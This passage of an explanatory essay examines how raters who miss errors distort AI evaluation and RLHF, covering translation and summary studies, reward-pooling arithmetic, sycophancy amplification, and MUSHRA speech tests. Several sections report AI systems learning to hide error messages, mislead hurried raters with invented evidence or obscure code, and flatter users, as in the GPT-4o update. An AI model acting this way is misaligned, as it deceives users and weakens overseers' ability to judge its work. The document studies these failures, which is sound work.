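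The missed errors mostly hid differences between systems and did not reverse their order. On overall scores, seven of the eight translations were statistically indistinguishable in WMT's ratings of these passages, while the professionals' scores fell into seven distinct groups. Both sets of ratings ranked Llama 3 70B last. When accuracy and fluency were rated separately, the best machine translation scored higher than the human translation on accuracy (83.7 to 80.8) but lower on fluency (84.1 to 87.1). Which one is better overall depends on how much each quality counts, as it did for tone and space in surround sound.

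Software can now do much of the rating. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an evaluator built on language models that matches experts at finding translation errors and ranks translations better than less expert human raters, at about a twentieth of the cost of experts. Its developers needed expert annotations to establish this, so experts still set the standard when software does the routine rating.

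### Summaries

Raters judging a summary have to decide whether it covers the right points, as well as whether it is accurate to its source. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite two studies, from 2010 and 2021, as finding that crowdworkers' ratings of summaries don't correlate with experts' ratings. If that is typical, hiring more crowdworkers would not reproduce the experts' rankings. Some of the disagreement could be over which points matter, so the finding doesn't show that the crowdworkers' preferences were wrong.

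The same paper reports that in an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and 65% of the hardest, where chance alone would give 50%. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement may have risen because someone pointed out an error the others had missed, or because people gave in to a confident colleague. Recording why each person changed their mind would show which of these happened.

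### Medical advice, code and images

Translators can find an error by comparing two texts on the screen. The fact that exposes a medical error may not be on the screen, as with the paracetamol dose, but a physician might know it or at least know to look it up.

Physicians and patients can also disagree about medical answers even when neither has missed an error. A physician may want an answer to list warning signs that a patient finds frightening. A useful comparison would therefore have both groups rate accuracy and tone separately, with errors planted in some of the answers.

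Errors can be even harder to notice in code. Suppose two programs produce the same order form for a shop, but in one of them, anyone who types a certain line into the name field can read the customer database. A rater who only tries out the forms will probably choose the prettier one. A programmer could easily do the same, so their expertise helps only if they read the code. Developers can also run automatic tests, which will catch this flaw if someone thought to test for it.

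Raters need expertise to see some errors in images but not others. Most people will notice a hand with six fingers, but far fewer will notice that two valves are swapped in a diagram of the heart. A cardiologist who spots the swap may be no better than anyone else at judging whether the colors look good. A picture of a sunset may have no errors to find, so a broad group of ordinary raters is the natural choice.

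These are predictions based on what each rater can see. The translation results make them plausible but can't show how large the gap would be in another field. Someone who misses four out of five errors in a translation may miss a larger or smaller share of the errors in code.

### How far experts disagree among themselves

Experts disagree with one another even when errors have a factual basis. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement among the professional MQM raters in Freitag's study was about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, where 1 is perfect. The strictest of the six Chinese–English raters gave 79% more error points on average than the most lenient, although all six had similar workloads with the same mix of systems.

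Zouhar and colleagues found that when raters saw three translations at once, two professionals' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 17 points out of 100. When the same professional unknowingly scored a translation twice, the scores differed by 10.5 points. The average scores of the best and worst of the ten translation sources were only about 19 points apart, so one professional's score for one passage is poor evidence about which system is better. An average over many passages can still be good evidence.

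Some of this disagreement is harmless in preference data. A strict translator and a lenient one can still pick the same translation from a pair, because each applies the same standard to both options. Differences in what they value, such as accuracy or fluency, can lead them to pick different translations.

Disagreement is probably greater when experts judge something that has not happened yet. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts in language technology and IT who scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of their scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point, some up and some down. The paper doesn't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages could come from as few as eight,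 so they are weak evidence of how much experts' scores change over time.

The main experiment tested how well a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, could learn to give the same scores as each expert. Before adaptation, it matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. The researchers then adapted the model using a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own account of their criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine experts.

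Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or that their explanations partly rationalize earlier scores. Both are plausible, but the small model may also have been bad at applying written criteria. The experiment measures how hard each expert is for this model to imitate, not how much the experts disagree, since two experts who always agreed could both be hard to imitate.

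A developer should find out why experts disagree before averaging their votes. Checking the source text should settle a disagreement between two translators about whether a date is wrong, but two experts who disagree about whether a business idea is innovative may have nothing to check.

The comparisons with results for both groups give this picture:

| Material | Who was compared | Did the order hold? | What the less expert raters missed |
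|---|---|---|---|
| Literary imitations, prompted AI | 28 MFA writers and 516 general readers | No, it reversed on writing quality | Clichés and overexplaining, unless they noticed and didn't mind |
| Literary imitations, fine-tuned AI | The same groups | Yes, but general readers favored the AI more | No clear omission |
| Chinese–English translation | Professional translators and crowdworkers | Only partly: one human translation fell from 2nd to 7th | Most of the gap between human and machine translations |
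| English–German translation | Professional translators and crowdworkers | Mostly, but a human paraphrase fell from 3rd to 5th | That freer wording can be accurate |
| English–Russian translation | Professional translators and WMT's raters, whose qualifications are unclear | Mostly, but WMT's raters could not separate most systems | 79% of the errors the professionals marked |
| Summaries | Experts and crowdworkers | No, the ratings did not correlate | Unclear, since the groups may have valued different points |

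## What training does with errors that raters miss

WMT's raters marked only about a fifth of the errors that professional translators found in the same text. Missing that many errors in an evaluation makes the ranking less reliable. In RLHF, it also affects later outputs, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the raters chose.

### Pooling votes from experts and untrained raters

Suppose output X is more polished than output Y but contains an error that only experts notice, like the friendly paracetamol answer with double the correct dose. Suppose also that the polish adds 1 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that any rater picks X, and that the error subtracts 3 for experts. Reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model are on the same scale.

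For untrained raters, X is one point ahead, so they pick it 73% of the time. For experts it is two points behind, and they pick it 12% of the time. If experts supply 10% of the labels, the pooled preference for X is:

0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 11.9% = 67.0%

Training fits the reward model to this pooled figure. The natural logarithm of 67.0/33.0 is 0.71, so the model learns to score X 0.71 points above Y. If every rater had noticed the error, the model would have scored X two points below Y.

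The experts' votes reduce X's lead from 1 to 0.71, so the pool's penalty for the error is 0.29 points. That is about a tenth of the penalty the experts think it deserves, roughly in line with their share of the labels.

| Labels from experts | Pooled preference for X | X's reward minus Y's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | +1.00 |
| 10% | 67% | +0.71 |
| 25% | 58% | +0.31 |
| 38% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 43% | −0.30 |
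| 100% | 12% | −2.00 |

Experts must supply about 38% of the labels before the reward model prefers the sound output. A more serious error would hardly lower this threshold, because each expert label counts as only one vote against X. Even if experts never picked X, they would need to supply about 32% of the labels. More polish would raise the threshold a lot, to 62% if polish were worth two points.

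Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters doesn't correct the error. The estimate of 0.71 is uncertain by about 0.4 either way with 100 labels and by about 0.04 with 10,000, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong answer. Adding labels only from untrained raters increases the error. If a developer has 100 labels, ten of them from experts, and buys 900 more from untrained raters, X's expected lead grows from 0.71 to 0.97.

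Having raters work independently is not enough to make their mistakes cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the mistakes must also be centered on the right answer, and 90 untrained raters who have never met can all lean towards the same wrong one.

### How optimization enlarges the gap

A reward gap of 0.71 is modest, and a third of the raters still picked Y. But the next stage of training exists to raise the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this stage in which training finds the best possible balance between a high score and staying close to the starting model. For two outputs, their result comes down to this:

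new odds of X = old odds of X × exp(β × reward gap)

β is a number that says how hard training pushes for reward. At β = 0 the model doesn't change. Here is what happens to a model that can answer only with X or Y, for the reward gap of 0.71:

| β | Starts with X 50% of the time | Starts with X 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% |
| 3 | 89% | 48% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% |

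At β = 1, the first model gives the flawed answer two thirds of the time, matching the share of raters who voted for it. At β = 5, it gives that answer almost every time.

Some errors raise an answer's score. An invented reference makes an answer look well sourced, and a rater who doesn't look it up will probably treat it like a real one. The reward model then learns to score answers with references higher, whether or not the references exist. If the language model produces invented references more readily than real ones, training can increase the number of fakes.

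Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions and added a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

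They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a simple way to optimize for reward without further training. Choosing from more replies produced more sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less on the others. The public reward models may be worse at recognizing correct answers than the ones AI companies use, so 30–40% is not an estimate for commercial chatbots.

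The theory also shows that strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Even if raters slightly favor agreement in most comparisons, a few comparisons in which they reject it almost unanimously can reverse the average gap. This gives some protection against blatant errors, which nearly everyone rejects, but little against the wrong dose, which only a few raters ever vote against.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

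Raters may also lack access to the information they need. AI systems now do long tasks with software tools, and a rater may see only a log or a final report.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when raters miss errors. In their model, the rater guesses what happened from what is visible and tends to prefer whichever attempt seems better under that guess. Ordinary RLHF treats that preference as a judgment of what really happened, so even with unlimited comparisons, it favors the system whose work looks best to the rater.

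The main example is an assistant that installs software. It has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and now tries to install a second program, which works half the time. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide error messages, in which case failure subtracts 6.

When the log shows nothing after the driver, the rater can think of two explanations. The assistant either hid a failed installation, for a total of −5, or stopped after the driver, for a total of 1. A rater who considers these equally likely values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure the rater can see.

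| What the assistant does | Success | Failure, true value | Failure, as the rater sees it | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, even though this rater dislikes hidden errors and half suspects there is one. With these numbers, RLHF would favor showing errors only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a blank log conceals a failure.

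Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A system shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference system, its work looks better to raters and they overestimate it by more on average. The reference here is the best possible system. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5 points.

RLHF can also teach a system to provide too much evidence of its work. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant requests a long log, which the user would rather not read. If the rater tends to assume that silence means the assistant did nothing, RLHF teaches it to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. Raters underestimate the system's work by less on average, but its true performance is worse. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole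 weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

The paper proves that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to fail in its setting. If what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, and RLHF prefers a system that isn't truly the best, that system must show one or both. The proof assumes a rater who weighs every possible explanation by its probability. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, and real raters would probably do worse.

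Adding skeptical raters carries a risk of overjustification. A rater who distrusts every short answer may teach a chatbot to pad its answers with evidence that nobody needs. Raters who can tell a sound short answer from an unsound one catch errors without encouraging this padding.

### Working out what raters believed

The rater who misses the wrong paracetamol dose can see the whole answer but lacks the knowledge to judge it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to such cases. Its example is a proposed mathematical proof, which a rater can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct.

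They suggest treating each vote as a judgment of what the rater thought they were seeing. They cite an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp. Developers who knew that people believed they were seeing a grasp could use the approval to reward real grasps. Likewise, a parent's vote for the friendly paracetamol answer could count as a vote for a friendly answer with the right dose.

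This would make a lot of otherwise misleading data usable, but it requires knowing what each rater believed. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to represent those beliefs but haven't tested the idea. In the dose example, the developer would also have to know the right dose to notice the rater's mistake, and could then just correct the label. The method looks more useful when the developer knows what raters tend to overlook but can't check every output.

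Lang and colleagues show that even when the rater's beliefs are known perfectly, the rater's votes can sometimes fit several sets of values equally well, and some of those values would still lead a system to hide errors. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three.

Raters' preferences can also depend on what they believe about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who sees a clip of the car on the cliff road may prefer it because it is faster. That is a good choice if the trained car will drive perfectly, but a terrible one otherwise. In a study with human raters, changing what people believed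 about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A test with planted errors would not reveal this kind of mistake, because the rater sees the clip correctly but is wrong about what the system will do after training.

### An experiment with hurried raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing to real people. The study used two small language models that are now long outdated.

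In one task, which tested reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program and write their own tests.

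The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then compared how often raters approved wrong outputs before and after RLHF:

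| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. With the first reward model, raters' error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

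Raters put in as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so raters relied on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. As a check, the researchers also trained models to be correct rather than to satisfy the flawed reward. Those models improved at the tasks, and their mistakes fooled people far less.

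Wen and colleagues' experiment partly tests the effect of limited time, because nobody could read the passage properly in three minutes. It didn't compare raters of different ability, so it can't show how much better experts would have done.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. For the reading task, the software cut each story off so early that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were trained on the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

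When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question. That makes sense for a model that can't determine the answer and can earn reward only through its argument.

They then repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and more realistic prompts, and giving both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup as well as on the missing stories.

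Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check long documents either. This is true of many raters, but in the original paper they didn't mention that the reward models lacked the story, and they presented the training as ordinary practice. A company that wanted correct answers would normally avoid giving its model questions it couldn't answer.

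The original experiment still usefully shows that when feedback contains almost no information about correctness, training can make a model more persuasive without changing its accuracy. This is an extreme case, and the experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens in normal RLHF. The corrected run suggests that a model will often learn to answer correctly if it can get reward by doing so.

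The replication reran only one of the three training setups and had no people judge the results. The corrected model still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether those answers had become more convincing. For programming, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

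Evidence from a commercial chatbot is less controlled but more realistic. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because that feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

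Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, though none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare the results. But some of the expert testers, experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new version, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

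OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

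However, the testers' warning was vague. OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI calls the testers experts because of their experience, and doesn't report testing whether they could detect sycophancy. It also hasn't published how many testers had doubts or how large the users' preference was. A company that cancelled a release whenever some testers felt uneasy might never release anything, so the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight.

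Still, the episode fits the pooled example well. Users noticed that an answer was warm and supportive, but many probably had trouble noticing that it was also bad advice. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and hears that it's a brave idea may press thumbs-up long before finding out how it goes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

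These users were also rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than having other people rate them, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will often prefer a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this, but having strangers rate the same conversations would be an easy way to do so.

OpenAI said it would:

- treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
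- add sycophancy to the tests a model must go through before release
- give more weight to what testers find in conversation
- sometimes let volunteers try a new version early

Most of these changes affect the decision to release a model. They can stop a sycophantic version from reaching users, but if the thumbs-up data goes into training unchanged, it will still reward agreeable answers.

### When missed errors do little harm

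Raters often miss errors, yet chatbots have improved, partly because many of the raters' mistakes are random. Suppose all the raters in the pooled example are experts, but 20% of their votes are coin tosses, perhaps because they are tired. The pooled preference for X rises from 12% to about 20%, and the reward gap shrinks from −2 to −1.4. The reward model still scores the sound output higher. These random votes do much less damage here than votes from even careful raters who can't see the error.

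The effect of training on a missed error also depends on whether the error tends to occur together with something raters like. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes how often a behavior occurs only if the behavior is correlated with the reward, or more exactly with exp(β × reward). Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of doses wrong, equally often in its warm and its curt answers, and raters never notice. Rewarding warmth will leave the error rate at about 2%.

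This independence may be uncommon. Raters often like detailed answers, which make more claims and so have more chances to be wrong. They may also like confident answers, and a model can sound confident by leaving out any mention of uncertainty.

A rare error usually stays rare after training. If a model gives the flawed output X once in 10,000 answers, training with a reward gap of 0.71 and β = 5 raises this to about 34 in 10,000. That increase would hardly affect a chatbot's average quality. It wouldn't matter if X were just a clumsy phrase, but it could be serious if X recommended an overdose.

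In other cases, raters miss the error but reward a quality that correct answers tend to have. A correct argument is often easier to make coherent than a wrong one, so raters who judge only coherence can still make a model more accurate. On most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward models scored corrections higher on average than agreement, and optimizing for reward then reduced sycophancy.

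To check which case applies before training, a developer could have experts mark the errors in a few hundred of the starting model's answers, without seeing the reward model's scores. If the answers with errors score higher on average than the rest, light training will probably produce more errors. Stronger training depends increasingly on the highest-scoring answers, so a few flawed ones among them can lead to more errors even if flawed answers score lower on average. The experts should therefore also examine a separate sample of the highest-scoring answers.

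## References, anchors and rating scales for generated outputs

Experts who look for errors in a model's outputs need something to compare those outputs with. In a codec test they can use the original recording, but a chatbot's answer or a generated song usually has no original, so researchers need a substitute.

The ITU does not always require a reference in general sound tests, and it describes a method in which listeners rate five to nine versions side by side without one. For generated music, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) recommends asking listeners which of two clips they prefer, since a request for a sad waltz has no single correct recording. These methods show what listeners like, but not whether they noticed its flaws.

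### Four substitutes for an original

A human-made work is often the easiest substitute reference to find. Researchers can put a person's recording of a sentence beside a synthetic voice reading it, or a novelist's paragraph beside a chatbot's. This gives raters an example of good work, but the human version may not be the best one in the test. In the experiment with literary imitations, even the trained writers slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to the human ones.

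An expert-verified reference answer helps non-expert raters check facts. Once a pharmacist has confirmed that the correct paracetamol dose for a particular child is 180 milligrams, a rater without medical training can reject an answer that gives 360. The reference is less useful for judging the rest of the answer. A rater who treats it as the standard may mark down sound advice about when to call a doctor because the pharmacist didn't mention it. If the pharmacist is wrong, all the raters who rely on the reference will make the same mistake.

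A matched pair is the closest equivalent to the hidden reference in BS.1116. An expert takes a correct answer, adds one error to a copy, and asks raters which version is better. The question has a right answer, and tone and layout can't affect the choice because they are identical. But this tests raters rather than the model, and only on errors the expert thought of. The edit can also leave an inconsistency that reveals the error. If the altered answer says 360 milligrams but still explains that a child needs 15 milligrams per kilogram and weighs 12 kilograms, a rater can catch the error with arithmetic alone.

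The fourth substitute is a degraded copy, which works as an anchor. It marks a low point on the scale but doesn't show how good an answer could be.

### A human voice as the reference

In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) studied the use of a human recording as the reference for synthetic speech. They collected 246,000 ratings from 492 native speakers of Hindi or Tamil. For each of 100 sentences, each rater graded a human recording, an anchor and the output of three text-to-speech systems (FastSpeech 2, VITS and StyleTTS 2). In the standard test, raters could also play the human recording labelled as the reference, as MUSHRA requires.

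For comparison, 15 listeners per language took a blind test. They heard the human recording and one system's version without knowing which was which, and scored the difference from −3 (the system is much worse) to +3 (the system is much better). These are the Hindi results:

| Version | Average MUSHRA grade | Blind comparison with the human recording |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 84.2 | – |
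| VITS | 67.7 | −0.10 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 66.7 | −0.11 |
| FastSpeech 2 | 64.2 | −0.66 |

In the blind test, VITS nearly matched the human recording and did much better than FastSpeech 2. In the MUSHRA test, it scored 16.5 points below the human recording and only 3.5 points above FastSpeech 2. The two tests conflicted even more in Tamil, where blind listeners preferred StyleTTS 2 54% of the time and the human voice 41% of the time, yet StyleTTS 2 scored almost 14 points lower than the human voice in the MUSHRA test. A smaller test in English showed the same pattern.

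Varadhan and colleagues attribute this to reference-matching bias, in which raters grade how closely a voice matches the labelled reference instead of how good it sounds. Close matching is the right standard for a codec, which is supposed to reproduce the original. But two people can read the same sentence with different rhythm and emphasis and both sound natural, so a synthetic voice can differ from the reference without being worse.

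In a later survey of 89 raters, 55% said they preferred one of two voices because it was closer to the reference. The survey listed that reason as an answer option, so the figure probably overstates how many raters would have given it unprompted. The gap between the two tests' results is better evidence.

The researchers then tried two changes. One removed the labelled reference, so raters still graded the human recording but nobody told them which version it was. The other gave raters a score sheet with separate entries for mistakes and for qualities such as liveliness. About 100 people per language took each test without score sheets, and 20 took each test with them. This table compares the human recording with the best system in each language:

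| | Standard test | No labelled reference | Score sheet | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi: human recording | 84.2 | 76.4 | 90.9 | 88.6 |
| Hindi: VITS | 67.7 | 68.8 | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| Hindi: gap | 16.5 | 7.6 | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| Tamil: human recording | 85.2 | 78.7 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Tamil: StyleTTS 2 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 88.8 | 91.1 |
| Tamil: gap | 13.8 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Removing the label more than halved the gap in Hindi and nearly closed it in Tamil. The Hindi gap shrank mostly because the human recording lost eight points, while VITS gained only one. The label there seems to have raised the human voice's score more than it lowered the synthetic one's. Score sheets alone barely changed the Hindi gap.

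The same bias could enter preference data if a developer shows raters a reference answer next to a chatbot's replies. Raters might pick whichever reply looks more like the reference, and the reward model would learn to score that resemblance highly. Mixing the reference in with the replies, unlabelled, should reduce this, but raters then can't use it to check facts. A developer could instead have one group check facts against the verified reference and another choose between replies without seeing it.

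### Raters who prefer the output to the reference

MUSHRA's screening rule can make the bias worse. It excludes listeners who often grade the hidden reference below 90, which makes sense only if the reference is nearly perfect. In the survey, only 42% of raters put a sample of the human recordings in the top band (80 to 100). As Varadhan and colleagues tightened the rule's cut-off, the human recording's average score rose and the systems' averages fell. The systems stayed in the same order, but they all looked further from human speech.

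Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SwitchCodec*, tested a neural codec with 20 experienced listeners and excluded data from any who graded the hidden reference below 90 or graded any other version above it. The second criterion makes some sense in a codec test, because a listener who grades a coded version above the original has probably mixed them up. But listeners will also do this when they can't hear a difference. Suppose a codec is perfect, and a listener gives it and the hidden reference slightly different grades, at random, on ten clips. The chance that the codec never gets the higher grade is 1 in 1,024. The rule would therefore exclude nearly every listener whose grades show that the codec is perfect. Wang and colleagues don't report how many listeners they excluded.

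Under the rule, no generated song could win a comparison with a human one, however good it was. Suppose 20 listeners compare the two. Twelve grade the generated song ten points higher and eight grade it ten points lower, so it leads by two points on average. The rule would remove the twelve who preferred the generated song, and the human song would win by ten points.

Matched pairs are a fairer way to screen these listeners. A musician could add a wrong note to a copy of a clip and keep every listener who notices it, regardless of which song they prefer.

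### Anchors that resemble the errors under test

A degraded copy is useful as an anchor only if its faults are like the ones raters will be judging, so Lechler and colleagues replaced the muffled anchor in their Cisco study with heavily compressed speech. According to the ITU, a good anchor should also lead listeners to use more of the scale without changing the order of the systems, and it should degrade every clip about equally. If a test has a low and a middle anchor, their grades should be about 20 to 30 points apart.

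In the Hindi test, Varadhan and colleagues used the traditional anchor, a copy of the human recording without its high frequencies. It averaged 70.8, above all three systems, so it couldn't mark the bottom of the scale. They think it scored this high because the filter leaves the speaker's natural rhythm and intonation intact.

For Tamil, the researchers made an anchor from StyleTTS 2's output by flattening the pitch, slowing the speech and adding mispronounced, skipped and repeated words. This anchor averaged 20.1. StyleTTS 2 still scored far below the human recording, so a suitable anchor did not remove the reference-matching bias. They see merit in dropping anchors, but their evidence is thin because they never tried both anchors in the same language or ran the test without an anchor. Without anchors, readers would also have less idea what a score of 70 means.

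*LILAC* (Yi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still used the standard filtered anchors, cut off at 3.5 and 7 kHz, to test neural speech codecs with 40 crowdworkers. Some of these codecs' faults don't resemble the muffling in those anchors. On one set of recordings, a speech recognizer transcribed about 10% of the words differently after LILAC had compressed them. An anchor with a few altered words would give listeners something to compare such changes with.

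For the paracetamol question, a copy of the answer full of spelling mistakes would be the equivalent of a muffled anchor. Nearly everyone would put it last, but that wouldn't show how serious a wrong dose is. Copies with medical errors make better anchors, perhaps one with a minor error and another with a dangerous error. Raters who can't spot the errors will grade these copies as highly as the sound answer, so the developer will know not to rely on their grades for accuracy.

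### Putting raters on the same scale

Raters who notice the same faults may still use the numbers differently. One gives everything between 70 and 90, and another uses the whole scale. ITU gives a formula in BS.1116 that brings their grades into line:

Z = (x − rater mean) / rater SD × panel SD + panel mean

Here x is the grade, Z is the adjusted grade, and SD is the standard deviation. All the averages and standard deviations come from the same session. Suppose a rater's grades have a mean of 80 and an SD of 10, while the whole panel's have a mean of 60 and an SD of 20. A grade of 85 is half an SD above this rater's own mean, so it moves to half an SD above the panel's:

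(85 − 80) / 10 × 20 + 60 = 70

The ITU requires this step when the scale has no descriptions at its intermediate points, and says that researchers can't interpret results from such a scale in absolute terms. A score of 70 then means that an output was somewhat better than average for this test, not that it was good.

Suppose Eva and Finn grade three songs on the same panel:

| | Song A | Song B | Song C |
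|---|---|---|---|
| Eva's grades | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Eva's grades, adjusted | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Finn's grades | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Finn's grades, adjusted | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The formula corrects for Eva's generosity and her use of a narrow part of the scale. Finn ranks the songs in the opposite order, and the formula can't change that because it only shifts and stretches each rater's grades. This is why a simple rescaling could align experienced and inexperienced listeners in the codec tests, where both groups ranked the codecs alike, but could not have reconciled the MFA writers with the general readers.

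The formula can also make meaningless variation look like strong opinions. Dev, the listener who graded every codec about 60, had an SD of only about 1, so on this panel the formula would turn his 62 into 92 and his 59 into 34. Researchers should remove raters like Dev before they adjust any scores. The formula also assumes that raters graded similar material. If one rater happened to get ten terrible answers, it would raise those answers' average score to the panel's average. This is a particular risk in preference projects where each rater sees different items.

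Asking raters to choose between two outputs avoids the problem because it involves no rating scale, but their choices don't always match the grades they would give. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies. The raters graded each reply from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two. They agreed with one another about equally well in both formats, but each person's choices matched their own grades only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, while in about 12% of cases raters reversed their preference. The raters had only general instructions about what quality meant, which may have made them less consistent.

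Combining grades from separate tests is harder still. Lechler and colleagues did it by setting the reference to 100 in every test, setting the anchor to its average across the tests, and rescaling the other grades to fit. ITU advises against using anchors this way, and the Hindi data show that even a reference's grade can shift between tests. When Varadhan and colleagues added a stronger system and a second copy of VITS to the test, the human recording's average fell from 84.2 to 76.4, while VITS gained about one point. Anyone who aligned the two tests by their references would have concluded that the same VITS system had improved by nine points.

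### Writing expertise into the criteria

Instead of adjusting the grades afterwards, researchers can tell raters what to count. On the score sheet in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, raters grade liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100, then count the mistakes. The final grade is the average of the three qualities minus these deductions:

- 25 points for each skipped word
- 10 for each severe mispronunciation
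- 5 for each mild mispronunciation, unnatural pause or change of speed, digital click or sudden change in loudness

A voice that averages 90 on the three qualities but skips one word and slightly mispronounces another therefore gets 60.

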